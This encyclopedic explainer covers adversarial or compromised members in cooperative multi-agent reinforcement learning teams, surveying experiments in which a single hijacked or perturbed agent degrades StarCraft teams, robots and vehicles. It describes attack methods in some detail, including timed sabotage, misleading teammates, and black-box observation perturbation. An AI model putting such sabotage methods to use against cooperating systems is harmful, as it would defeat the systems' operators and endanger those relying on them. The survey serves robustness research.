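# Compromised or adversarial members inside cooperative multi-agent teams

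## What is a cooperative team of learning agents, and how can a member go wrong?

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn, by trial and error, to maximise a reward they all share. An agent here is any program that observes something and acts on it, such as the controller of a warehouse robot, a traffic light, a drone in a swarm or a soldier in a video game. Researchers usually train such a team on the assumption that every member will do its part, but a motor can burn out or an intruder can take over a controller. A *compromised member* is one that, for any reason, no longer follows the behaviour the team learned. The other members are *honest*. A compromised member that works to lower the team's reward is an *adversary*, and so is anyone who steers it to do so.

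Part of the vocabulary for faulty team members comes from older engineering work on unreliable computers. Learning agents differ in that nobody writes their responses to a faulty teammate by hand. Honest members rely on whatever they learned in training, which in most cases included no faulty teammates.

### One reward, many partial views

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly receives an observation, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions based on its observations. Training adjusts the policy to increase the *return*, the total reward over an episode, usually with later rewards counting slightly less. In a cooperative team, all members receive the same reward. This gives them a common goal but makes it hard to tell how much each member contributed. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) list this difficulty among the drawbacks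 of a shared reward in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

The standard model of such a team is the *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP. The name comes from Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, a paper first presented in 2000. One of their examples is a pair of robots pushing a box: talking takes time that could go into pushing, so each robot must often act on its own sensors alone. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, build the model from eight parts:

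$$(N,\; S,\; A,\; P,\; R,\; \Omega,\; O,\; \gamma).$$

$N$ is the set of agents and $S$ is the set of possible states of the world. $A$ is the set of joint actions (one action per agent), $P$ gives the probability of each next state, and $R$ is the shared reward. $\Omega$ is the set of possible observations, and the function $O$ gives each agent its own observation. The discount on later rewards, $\gamma$, is at least 0 and less than 1.

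A time step runs like this. The world is in state $s_t$. Agent $i$ receives its observation, adds it to its history $h_t^i$, and draws an action from its policy $\pi^i(a \mid h_t^i)$. All the actions take effect together as the joint action $\mathbf{a}_t$, the world moves to a new state, and everyone receives the same $r_t = R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)$. The team wants the joint policy $\pi$ that maximises

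$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right].$$

In general, no agent sees the full state or what the other agents see. Bernstein and colleagues proved that, under these conditions, even the two-agent problem over a limited number of steps is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, so no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. (Such an algorithm does exist for a single agent that sees everything.) Because exact solutions are impractical in general, practitioners settle for approximate policies, usually learned in simulation.

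A large advantage of simulation is that it gives access to the full state. In *centralised training with decentralised execution*, the learning algorithm uses that state and every agent's history, while each finished policy uses only its own agent's history. This arrangement also introduces the assumption of good behaviour. Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, point out that agents learn to coordinate with teammates whose actions they may not be able to see. Their expectations about those teammates hold only while the teammates act as they learned to.

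### QMIX and MAPPO

Two families of training method recur in experiments on compromised members. One rests on action values. An action value $Q$ is an estimate of the return that will follow if an agent takes a given action now and acts well afterwards. In the method of Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, each agent $a$ has a network that computes $Q_a$ from its own history, and during training a further "mixing" network combines these into a single team value $Q_{tot}$, subject to

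$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_a} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } a .$$

The team value $Q_{tot}$ never falls when one agent's value rises. QMIX ensures this by keeping the mixing network's weights non-negative, and the global state determines those weights. At execution, if each agent picks the action with its own highest value, the resulting joint action has the highest $Q_{tot}$, so the agents no longer need the mixing network. An earlier method got the same property by adding up the individual values. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains QMIX as a generalisation of that sum to other, possibly nonlinear, functions that never decrease.

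QMIX cannot exactly represent situations where one agent's best action depends on what another agent does at the same moment. *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues, 2020) observes that QMIX's team value is also calculated as if every agent picks its best action, so it is inaccurate when one does not.

MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation) is a policy-gradient method, named after a single-agent algorithm that keeps each update small. It adjusts the policy's parameters directly, rather than comparing action values, so that actions that turned out better than expected become more likely. A second network, the *critic*, provides the expectation by estimating the return from the current situation. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) gave the critic global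 information and the policy only the agent's own observation. Only training uses the critic, so each agent can still act alone afterwards. Where the agents are of one kind, Yu and colleagues let them share a single set of weights, so a team of five is five copies of the same policy, each receiving its own observations.

MAPPO and QMIX are several years old, but researchers still test attacks on teams trained with them. In *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025) attacked teams they had trained with each method.

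### A small battle as test bed

Many of the experiments use SMAC, a benchmark based on the strategy game StarCraft II and introduced in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019). SMAC consists of 14 short battles, without the game's economy or base-building. A separate learning agent controls each unit on one side, and the game's scripted AI controls the other side.

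The map 2s3z gives each side two Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, and three Zealots, which fight at close range. Each agent can see within a radius of nine and attack within a radius of six. It observes the distance, relative position, health, shield and type of every unit in view, and also the last action of each ally in view. It can move, attack an enemy within range, or stop. The default reward is based on damage dealt and enemies killed, with a bonus for winning. Researchers mostly report the win rate, and running out of time counts as a loss.

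Winning depends on coordination, above all on *focus fire*, in which several units shoot the same enemy until it dies, then move on together without wasting shots. On 2s3z, Yu and colleagues measured median win rates of 100% for uncompromised MAPPO teams and 95.3% for uncompromised QMIX teams over six training runs, so the map's difficulty would not explain why such a team starts losing once a member goes wrong.

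SMAC is a limited test of trust, though. *SMACv2* (2022), which introduced a successor benchmark, notes that SMAC units have no explicit channel for messages during play. No unit can therefore send another a false message. An agent also cannot tell a dead teammate from one that is out of sight.

### Five ways for a member to go wrong

A team member can go wrong by stopping, acting at random, relying on corrupted observations, taking actions chosen by an adversary, or sending false messages.

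- Stopping is what a plain hardware fault produces, such as a flat battery or a dead motor. The others lose a pair of hands, and perhaps find an obstacle in the way.
- Random actions typically come from a software error or a faulty actuator. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, put them in the same model as hostile behaviour, but random errors have no aim, and now and then a random action is even the right one.
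- Corrupted observations can come from sensor spoofing, where somebody feeds a vehicle a false GPS or LiDAR reading. The member still runs the team's policy, only on false input, and so does not do what the policy would have chosen for the real situation. Andam and colleagues give the case of two agents who must intercept a moving target together and who each see it in a different place.
- An adversary chooses a member's actions after a hijack, when an intruder has control of the machine. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, stress that screening messages does not help here, because the harm lies in the executed action.
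- False messages come most simply from a malicious participant, for instance a vehicle from another fleet that reports a clear junction when the junction is blocked.

A defence against one of these may not work against another. Li, Mao and colleagues ran 82,620 experiments on robot hands, drone swarms, traffic lights and voltage control, in which they disturbed the agents' observations, their actions or the environment. Robustness to one kind of disturbance was a poor predictor of robustness to the others, and robustness to weak noise on every agent was a poor predictor of robustness to stronger noise on a single one. Their attacks on actions were milder than a hijack. The single targeted agent followed its ordinary policy with weight 0.8 and the disturbing one with weight 0.2, whereas a hijacked member follows the hostile policy all the time.

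Computer scientists draw a coarser distinction, between a crash and a *Byzantine fault*. *Replication Management using the State Machine Approach* (Schneider, 1990) defines one kind of crash, the fail-stop failure, in which a component enters a state that lets others detect its failure and then stops. A component with a Byzantine fault may do anything, including conspire with other faulty components. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 2019), a reprint of a 1982 paper about generals with traitors among them. A Byzantine member can look normal while it does harm, so the honest members may never find out. Crashes in learned teams often don't fit Schneider's definition neatly. For example, when a SMAC unit dies out of sight of its teammates, they have no direct way of knowing that it has stopped.

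### What the attacker may do

Whether a team withstands an attack depends on what the attacker can do, which researchers specify in a *threat model*. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the threat model into the adversary's knowledge, capability and objective. The objective is nearly always to reduce the team return, while knowledge and capability vary a good deal.

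Most studies assume that only one or a few members are compromised. Lin and colleagues justify this by arguing that an intruder in a real distributed system may well get into one node and have no way into the rest. *Vulnerability Analysis* selects the compromised member at random so that a lucky choice does not inflate the result. But a real attacker who could choose would presumably target the member whose loss hurts the team most, in which case random selection understates the danger.

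Threat models also differ in what each side knows. Honest members may know which of them is compromised, but the harder and more realistic case is that they do not. In a *white-box* threat model, the attacker knows the policy's weights and architecture. In a *black-box* model, the attacker may have recorded observations and actions, observations alone, or only the ability to inject noise. Andam and colleagues note that assuming less knowledge makes a threat model apply more widely but usually makes the attack weaker. Sun and Wang compare an insider, which sees the team's planned joint action before replacing its own part of it, with an attacker that must commit without seeing the plan. No team policy does better against the insider than the best deterministic one, but the team may need to randomise against the other attacker, which unpredictability can hinder.

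An *adaptive* attacker knows the defence and optimises against it. A defence that has only faced attacks designed before it existed has therefore not been tested hard. Once the honest members' policies are fixed, the attacker can treat them as part of the environment, so finding the most damaging behaviour is an ordinary single-agent learning problem. Lin and colleagues attacked teams in this way, and Li, Guo and colleagues used the same observation to prove that a worst-case adversary exists for any fixed team policy.

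The last element is the budget, which for corrupted observations is usually a number $\epsilon$ with $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$. This means the perturbation $\delta$ can change each entry of the observation by at most $\epsilon$. A budget can also limit how often the adversary strikes. Mguni and colleagues, who train teams against induced faults, penalize their adversary for each fault. As the penalty goes to zero, the adversary can gain by striking everywhere, and the team learns to be so cautious that its ordinary performance may suffer.

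| Work | Who is compromised | What the attacker changes | What the attacker sees | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | One member, fixed beforehand | Observations | The victim's observations and network weights | Small changes to the observation |
| Li, Guo and colleagues | One member, fixed for the episode | Actions | The victim's history, and who is compromised | None on the actions |
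| Mguni and colleagues | One member at a time, possibly changing | Actions | The team's joint behaviour, in training | A cost per fault, or a cap on their number |
| Andam and colleagues | Some or all members | Observations | All observations, or nothing | $\epsilon$ per entry |
| Sun and Wang | A fixed, hidden group | Actions | The planned joint action | None |

### Robustness, resilience and the worst case

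Suppose a power grid goes through an earthquake. One can ask how much of the supply it keeps up during the shock, and one can ask how well it gets back to normal afterwards. Li, Mao and colleagues, whose example this is, call these *robustness* and *resilience*, and complain that work on multi-agent learning often treats the words as synonyms. Write $G_k = \sum_{t \ge k} \gamma^t r_t$ for the discounted reward that the team collects from time $k$ onward. For a fixed policy $\pi$ and a disturbance $u$ drawn at random from a set of possible ones, their two definitions are then

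$$J_{\text{rob}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u,\,s_0}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[\,G_0 \mid \pi, u, s_0\,]\,\big],$$

$$J_{\text{res}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u,\,s_u}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[\,G_{t_u} \mid \pi, s_u\,]\,\big].$$

The robustness formula starts the episode from an ordinary state $s_0$ and includes $u$ in the inner expectation because the disturbance acts throughout. The resilience formula starts from $s_u$, the state the disturbance left behind when it ended at time $t_u$, and the team then continues without disturbance. A team can have either property without the other. When a member is compromised, resilience applies only after someone has repaired or removed that member.

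Both formulas average over disturbances, as if nature drew them from a hat. An adversary picks. The quantity that matters against it is the *worst-case return*, which Sun and Wang define for an episode of $H$ steps as

$$W(\pi) = \inf_{q}\; \mathbb{E}^{\pi,q}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} R_h\right],$$

where $q$ ranges over everything the compromised members could do.

A policy can have a higher average return than another but a lower worst-case return. In a hypothetical task for two robots, policy A earns 10 when both robots follow it and 0 when one sabotages the job, while policy B earns 7 and 6 in the same cases. If sabotage happens in one episode out of a hundred, A averages 9.9 and B averages 6.99, so selecting by average return picks A despite its worst case of 0. Ordinary training favors A even more, because its objective $J(\pi)$ is calculated as if everyone follows the policy. States that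 only a saboteur would cause don't contribute to this objective, so training doesn't push the honest members to behave sensibly in them.

Li, Mao and colleagues found that teams that performed better when undisturbed were also more robust to mild disturbances, but the link weakened steadily as the disturbances did more damage. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, a team that won 98.9% of its battles won none when one member was under attack. Averages can hide failures even when every member is honest. Gross and colleagues search for starting positions from which a trained team does badly without any interference. In one version, they count an episode as a failure if its return falls more than two standard deviations below the team's own mean.

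Watching a team under a real attack does not reveal its worst case either, because the attacker may not be doing as much damage as it could. The return observed on average is therefore only an upper bound on $W(\pi)$. Sun and Wang constructed two one-step problems that produce exactly the same public record of plans and rewards. The learner gives up no return on that record in either problem, yet in at least one of them its shortfall from the best achievable worst case grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

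## How much damage can one bad member do?

Attack experiments give only a lower bound on the damage one bad member can do. In StarCraft teams of three to nine units, a single bad unit often takes a team from winning nearly every battle to winning almost none. In a team of 25 Marines, one bad unit reduces wins by only a quarter to a third.

### One Stalker out of five

Lin and colleagues published what they believed to be the first study of this kind in 2020. They attacked a QMIX team on the map 2s3z through one of its two Stalkers, while the other four units kept the policies they had learned. The attacker first learns which actions by the Stalker would reduce the team's reward the most, then alters what the Stalker observes so that the Stalker's own network picks those actions.

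To find harmful actions, Lin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a new policy for the Stalker that minimises the team's reward. Two simpler methods are to take the action the Stalker's network rates lowest, or the one that gives the lowest team value $Q_{tot}$. Both ratings assume good play from then on, so they are a poor guide to the worst outcome. To test the choice of harmful actions by itself, they let each method control the Stalker directly for 500 games.

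| How the Stalker chose its actions | Average team reward | Team win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Normal policy | 20.00 | 99.80% |
| At random | 11.10 | 3.40% |
| Lowest team value $Q_{tot}$ | 10.58 | 1.41% |
| Lowest value by its own network | 10.52 | 1.00% |
| Learned adversarial policy | 9.39 | 0% |
| Learned policy that avoids hard-to-induce actions | 9.35 | 0% |

The paper's abstract gives the normal win rate as 98.9%. Even when a Stalker only acts at random, the team wins about 96 fewer games in every 100, so on this map the win rate is barely useful for distinguishing a broken unit from a hostile one. The reward is slightly more useful.

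A Stalker that takes its lowest-valued actions walks out of the enemy's sight and stays there, and it is still alive after its team has lost. Under the learned policy, it also leaves at the start and hides until its team is nearly beaten, but then it walks towards the enemy and gets killed. It sometimes lures some of its teammates along.

These actions were not easy to induce through the Stalker's observations, because an observation on this map is a list of only 96 numbers between −1 and 1, which leaves less room for hidden changes than an image does. Changing one number also tended to move the values of all the actions in the same direction, so Lin and colleagues changed two at a time, choosing pairs that raised the value of the target action while lowering the others. They increased the step size until the Stalker switched to the target action. They also penalised the adversarial policy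 for choosing targets to which the Stalker's network gave a much lower value than its top action, because those were often impossible to induce.

With both measures in place, altered observations cut the team's reward by 10.62, compared with 10.65 for direct control. The changes to the 96 numbers totaled 8.33 on average. So an attacker who knows a member's network weights and can corrupt its sensors at every step can do about as much harm as one who controls it directly.

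### A traitor among eleven Marines

In *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022) compared an attack by a "traitor" with attacks on observations and on rewards. The traitor, the team's first unit, learned to hurt the team using only its own observations, while its teammates' policies stayed fixed. In the observation test, the attacker changed each entry of the agents' observations by at most 0.05. Unlike the other two attacks, the reward attack corrupted training, by reversing the sign of the largest 10% of rewards in each episode.

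| Team | No attack | Altered observations | Corrupted training rewards | One traitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX, 2s3z | 96.88% | 9.38% | 0% | 0% |
| MAPPO, 2s3z | 100% | 65.62% | 0% | 0% |
| QMIX, 11m | 100% | 0% | 0% | 6.25% |
| MAPPO, 11m | 100% | 31.25% | 0% | 0% |

Each win rate comes from 32 battles, so the 6.25% is two wins. MAPPO teams did much better than QMIX teams with altered observations, but no better against a traitor. The paper's text gives win rates below 15% under altered observations, which is true only of QMIX. The teams with corrupted rewards learned to run away. Damaging the enemy normally brings the largest rewards, so reversing the signs punished the teams for doing it.

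On 2s3z, the loss of one fighter could account for nearly all of this damage. A Stalker that hides for the whole battle is as good as absent, and in Lin and colleagues' test that alone brought the win rate down to about 1%.

The 11m results, by contrast, suggest that the loss of one Marine's firepower isn't the whole explanation. Guo and colleagues made this map, with 11 Marines on each side, from a standard one on which 10 Marines face 11. Trained teams of ten win almost every battle on the standard map, so ten Marines have enough firepower to win. But ten honest Marines with a traitor as their eleventh member lose almost every battle against the same number of enemies. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the winning teams had trained as ten, whereas these ten had trained with an eleventh Marine that did its part. A cleaner test would remove the traitor and have the same ten fight without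 it.

### Sabotage only some of the time

A member that sabotages its team at every step would be easy to notice, so it matters how little sabotage is enough to do damage. In *Weaponizing Actions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, McCalmon and colleagues replaced one member's actions in 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the time steps. They attacked a QMIX team on 3m, where three Marines fight three others. They also attacked teams playing two simple games after training with MADDPG, a method whose critics see every agent's observations and actions during training. In cooperative navigation, three agents must spread out over three landmarks. In physical deception, two agents must keep an opponent from working out which of two landmarks is the target.

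Liu and colleagues tried four attacks:

- a random attack, which strikes at random moments;
- a timed attack, which strikes when the member's policy strongly prefers one action, a sign that the choice matters;
- a counterfactual attack, which picks the actions expected to change the teammates' behaviour the most;
- a zero-sum attack, which learns to minimise the team's reward.

When the attacker sabotaged a quarter of the steps, the team's win rate on the StarCraft map 3m fell from 95.5% to between 13.5% and 52.8%, depending on the attack and how much the attacker knew. When it sabotaged every step, all four attacks cut the win rate to zero. The reward losses that the paper highlights range from 33% in cooperative navigation to 89.6% in StarCraft, both from the timed attack at full rate. Knowing the teammates' policies made little difference to the timed attack. In navigation, it reduced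 reward by 33.1% when the attacker had full access to those policies and by 33.0% when the attacker had to build imitations of them from recorded behaviour.

These percentages are a poor way to compare tasks. The attack that cut the navigation reward by a third also cut the average number of occupied landmarks by 65%, from 1.61 to 0.56. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the team lost every battle when its reward fell by 53%.

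The counterfactual attack produced the most interesting behaviour. In one navigation episode, the compromised agent left its landmark just before a teammate reached one, and the teammate then stood between two empty landmarks until the end. But the attack was often no stronger than the others, probably because errors in predicting the teammates built up over several steps.

Hu and Zhang (2022), in *Sparse Adversarial Attack in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, had the attacker learn both when to strike and what to do. They charged it a fee $\lambda$ for every action it changed. With one compromised member, the attacker minimises

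$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t) + \lambda \sum_t \mathbf{1}[a_t \neq a_t^*]\right],$$

where $a_t^*$ is the action the member would normally have taken and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the two differ and 0 otherwise. A larger $\lambda$ leads to fewer strikes.

Learning when to attack helps because an action valued only slightly below the best one can make a large loss possible later. Hu and Zhang give an example in which the best action at one point is worth 50 and the alternative 48, while at a second point the values are 50 and 49. A rule that attacks where the gap is widest picks the first point. But the action worth 49 at the second point leads to a state where one more bad action earns −100. The value of 49 doesn't reflect this risk because it assumes good play from there on.

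The table shows what one compromised member did to Hu and Zhang's QMIX teams. The researchers trained each attack five times, dropped the runs with the highest and lowest win rates, and tested the other three in 1,000 battles each.

| Map | Team size | Normal win rate | Win rate under attack | Steps changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 3 | 97.2% | 0% | about 4 of 23 |
| 3s_vs_4z | 3 | 90.8% | 46–49% | 20–24 of about 170 |
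| 2s3z | 5 | 97.5% | about 0.5% | about 11 of 120 |
| 8m | 8 | 87.9% | 0.1–0.2% | 5–7 of 27 |
| 1c3s5z | 9 | 99.5% | 0–0.1% | about 4 of 45 |
| 25m | 25 | 98.4% | 66–74% | 45–52 of about 60 |

The damage one bad member can do depends partly on the size of the team. One Marine in 25 could not make the team lose, even by misbehaving most of the time. When the attacker controlled five of the 25 and changed only about 7% of each one's actions, the team's win rate fell to 16–19%. But team size doesn't explain everything. On 3s_vs_4z, the attacker controlled one of three Stalkers, and the team still won about half its battles. Stalkers can shoot at Zealots from a distance and back away, which probably takes less coordination.

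The damage also depends on which member is compromised. On 1c3s5z, the attacker in the table controlled the team's one large unit, and four changed actions were enough. When Hu and Zhang instead gave the attacker two of the smaller units, the team still won 25–30% of its battles, even though the attacker changed about two thirds or more of those units' actions. A figure for "one bad member" therefore means little without the team's size and the member's role.

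### Misleading the others on purpose

A saboteur that hides gives up most of its chances to mislead its teammates. *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack that relies on misleading them. It is named after minority influence, the social psychology term for a few people swaying a larger group. The attacker controls one member and influences the others only through that member's actions. It trains against them in a simulator, where it sees the full state, but it doesn't need their network weights or rewards. After training, it acts only on its own observations.

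To train such an attacker, one has to measure how much it influences a teammate. Researchers who study cooperation often use *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Here the two things are the attacker's current action $a_t^\alpha$ and the next action $a_{t+1}^i$ of teammate $i$. Given the state $s_t$ and the honest members' current actions $\mathbf{a}_t^\nu$, their mutual information is

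$$I = H(a_{t+1}^i \mid s_t, \mathbf{a}_t^\nu) - H(a_{t+1}^i \mid s_t, \mathbf{a}_t^\nu, a_t^\alpha),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty.

However, the attacker can increase $I$ without changing the teammate's behaviour. It only has to make its own action a better predictor of the teammate's next action, which reduces the subtracted entropy. An attacker that goes along with its teammate could therefore score well and do no harm. This is also easier than influencing the teammate, since the attacker is still learning and the teammates' policies are fixed.

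Li and colleagues therefore kept only the entropy term $H(a_{t+1}^i \mid s_t, \mathbf{a}_t^\nu)$. They trained a network $p_\phi$ to predict the teammate's next action, and averaged its predictions over the actions the attacker might take. Averaging removes the effect of the attacker's particular action, so the attacker gets no reward for fitting in with the teammate. Increasing the entropy pushes the teammate's average behaviour towards choosing every action with equal probability.

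But a random teammate is not the most harmful one, so Li and colleagues replaced the uniform distribution with a target. A second learning agent, the "targeted adversarial oracle", sees the full state during training and proposes a harmful action $\tau_i$ for each teammate. It receives the same reward as the adversary. It can thus learn to propose actions that are both damaging and within the attacker's power to bring about. In games with separate actions, such as SMAC, the attacker's reward at each step becomes

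$$r_t^\alpha - \lambda \sum_i \Big\| \mathbb{E}_{\tilde a \sim \pi^\alpha}\big[p_\phi(\cdot \mid s_t, \tilde a, \mathbf{a}_t^\nu)\big] - \mathbf{1}_{\tau_i} \Big\|_1 .$$

The first term rewards the attacker for direct damage. The rest penalises it for the distance between each teammate's predicted behaviour and the target, where $\mathbf{1}_{\tau_i}$ puts all the probability on $\tau_i$ and $\lambda$ sets the weight. The attacker needs the oracle only during training.

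Li and colleagues tested the attack on MAPPO teams in six SMAC tasks and six tasks in which several agents control the joints of one simulated body. It beat all four rival attacks in 10 of the 12 tasks. This result ranks the attacks but does not by itself show how much the teams' performance dropped. Further tests on two of the tasks supported the argument against mutual information. An attacker trained with it often did worse than one trained with no influence term, and the attacker did worse as mutual information was given more weight.

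On the 10m_vs_11m map, the attack disrupted the team in two ways. Some Marines detoured north and arrived late, so the first group met the whole enemy force alone. Those who did fight shot at different enemies instead of focusing their fire. The oracle's proposals matched this pattern. Early on, it suggested northward moves to two of the Marines, and during the fight it gave them different targets. For a Marine that the attacker could hardly influence, its proposals were more random. Preventing that Marine from playing well was apparently the best the attacker could do.

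The attack also worked on real machines. Li and colleagues gave ten small wheeled robots, called e-puck2s, the task of gathering in one place. The robots and the attacker had both trained in simulation. The attacker controlled one robot and tried to maximise the distances between robots. The researchers ran each attack ten times. Under the rival attacks, the bad robot drove away and the others gathered as usual. Under Li and colleagues' attack, one of the nine honest robots joined the bad robot instead of the group. Their attack scored higher than each rival, and the differences were statistically significant. The damage was still far less than the total defeats in StarCraft.

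### Attacks that need less access or less time

More recent work has reduced what an attacker needs. Andam and colleagues assumed an attacker that can read and alter observations but knows nothing about the team's actions, rewards or networks. Their attack first trains a network to predict each agent's observation from those of the others, which is possible because cooperating agents see overlapping parts of the same scene. It then looks for small changes to the observations that make the predictions fail, so that the agents have conflicting information about, say, which enemy is weakest. Observations from 1,000 steps of play could be enough to train the network. On 10m_vs_11m, the attack did nearly as much damage as one with full access to the policies.

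Andam and colleagues also tried an attacker that cannot read the observations. It adds a fixed pattern of $+\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$ to each agent's input, and the patterns are at right angles to each other so that the agents' errors don't line up. This was often effective in food-gathering and warehouse tasks, but on several StarCraft maps it was hardly better than random noise. In the food-gathering tasks, the attack based on predictions made episodes up to 285% longer, which would not show up in a count of finished tasks.

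However, neither attack is really a case of one bad member. Andam and colleagues usually altered every agent's observations, and the prediction-based attack stayed strong when they altered the observations of at least half the team.

An attacker may not need to belong to the team. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes attacks by an agent that is on neither side. Its presence cut the win rate of a team of eight Marines from 95% to 8%, and on another map a team's win rate fell from 96% to zero. Neither team had lost a member, so a missing fighter cannot explain these defeats.

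In February 2026, He, Yu and colleagues presented a faster version of the attack on a single Stalker in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to generate each change to an observation based on the previous changes. Lin and colleagues' method has to search for a new change at every step, whereas the transformer generates one in a single pass. In single-agent games and control tasks, this took 1.5 to 2.6 milliseconds, compared with 4 to 19 for the other methods in the comparison.

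He and colleagues then used it against one Stalker in a QMIX team on 2s3z. It reduced the team's reward more than any other attack they tried, including one designed for cooperative teams. However, the cooperative-team attack appears to be a weaker version of Lin and colleagues' attack. In 2020, that weaker version cut the reward by 8.36, while the best version cut it by 10.62 and brought the win rate to zero. A newer attack therefore can't lower the win rate any further on this map.

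Other recent attacks serve mainly as training opponents. Wolfpack, for example, attacks one agent and then the teammates who respond to that agent.

### Limits of these benchmarks

SMAC battles exaggerate small differences because the scripted enemy exploits any weakness, and a team that narrowly loses scores the same as one that never fired a shot. With Guo and colleagues' traitor present, the ten honest Marines of the MAPPO team killed an average of 6.3 of the 11 enemies but won no battles. Tasks with graded results, such as covering landmarks or gathering robots, do register partial failure.

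The honest members could also respond only in ways they had already learned, because their policies stayed fixed. Nobody could repair or expel the bad unit, and a battle lasts a couple of hundred steps at most. The experiments therefore measure robustness and hardly test resilience.

These experiments may overstate the damage, because most of the attackers trained against the same policies they later faced, in the same simulator, which an intruder in a real system may not be able to do. They may also understate it, because the experimenters usually chose the compromised member for convenience, often taking the first in the list, and so may have missed the most damaging choice.

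Lost battles are also a poor measure of safety, because a team can finish its task and still cause an accident on the way. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* therefore measures damage as a safety cost. In one experiment, six simulated vehicles cross an intersection and the attacker alters one vehicle's observations by at most 0.04 per entry. The average cost per episode was higher when the attacker chose that vehicle's target actions with the paper's selection method than when it did not. In the full attack, the attacker also tries to predict how the honest vehicles will compensate for the bad one. An attacker has less reason to do this when the team is tested against a fixed, scripted enemy.

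## Why do the other members not cope?

Honest members cope badly mainly because ordinary training almost never exposes them to a failing teammate and doesn't reward them for dealing with one. The best evidence is that changing only the training can repair much of the damage. Researchers have also blamed faulty value estimates, broken conventions and shared network weights. QMIX's value estimates can provably go wrong, but teams trained by other methods collapse too. The explanation based on shared weights is still mostly conjecture.

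### Lost help and misled teammates

A compromised member can do damage in two ways. The team loses its help, and the honest members may act badly because of what it does. Write $J_0$ for the team return when everyone is honest, $J_{\text{off}}$ for the return when one member is merely switched off, and $J_{\text{sab}}$ for the return when that member sabotages the team. Then

$$J_0 - J_{\text{sab}} = (J_0 - J_{\text{off}}) + (J_{\text{off}} - J_{\text{sab}}).$$

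The first bracket is the loss from the member's absence, and the second is the extra loss from sabotage. An experiment that measures only $J_0$ and $J_{\text{sab}}$ can't separate them. Lin and colleagues' attack on a Stalker has this problem because a hiding Stalker already turns five against five into four against five, and they didn't compare it with a missing Stalker.

Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested a case much closer to a member simply being absent. They disabled one randomly chosen unit so that it stood still. On 2s3z, this cut a QMIX team's win rate from 97.6% to zero. A team that had trained with disrupted links between its members still won 81.7% of its battles with a unit disabled, so four working units can usually win. Missing firepower therefore explains at most about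 16 points of the ordinary team's 97.6-point drop, and the rest comes from its failure to fight differently.

Because absence already brings the win rate on 2s3z to zero, sabotage can't lower it further. The two are easier to compare in larger teams. On 8m, Lee and colleagues' QMIX team won 13.3% of its battles with one unit disabled, while Hu and Zhang's team won almost none with one saboteur. On 1c3s5z, the win rate was 35.4% with two units disabled, and 25–30% when Hu and Zhang's attacker controlled two of the smaller units. These gaps are small and come from different training runs and different choices of unit, so they are weak evidence that sabotage did much more harm than absence.

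The navigation task of Liu and colleagues gives better evidence that honest members do worse than usual. The normal team covered 1.61 of the three landmarks on average, but only 0.50 when one agent acted at random throughout, a drop of 1.11. An agent can cover only one landmark at a time, so losing one agent's help could lower the average by at most 1.0, and by only about 0.54 if the three agents normally contributed equally. The two honest agents must have covered fewer landmarks than usual, either because the bad agent confused them or because it got in their way.

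Deliberately misleading the other members made the most difference when the attacker struck rarely. When a quarter of the steps were attacked, the team lost 0.60 landmarks under Liu and colleagues' counterfactual attack and 0.30 under random strikes. When every step was attacked, the two did equal damage. In the deception task, the counterfactual attack did less harm than random strikes at every rate. Misleading the others can therefore add to the damage, but a saboteur can often do as much harm without it.

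### Situations that training left out

*Coach-assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) presents a case in which no agent misleads another. Two agents on a 10 × 10 grid must touch two buttons within 20 steps. The team loses 1 point for each step and gains 5 for each button. Each agent observes only its own position.

When one agent in a QMIX team trained on this task was frozen, the other took the shortest path to its own button, touched it, and then wandered without ever trying the second button. An agent from a team that had trained with occasional crashes touched both buttons.

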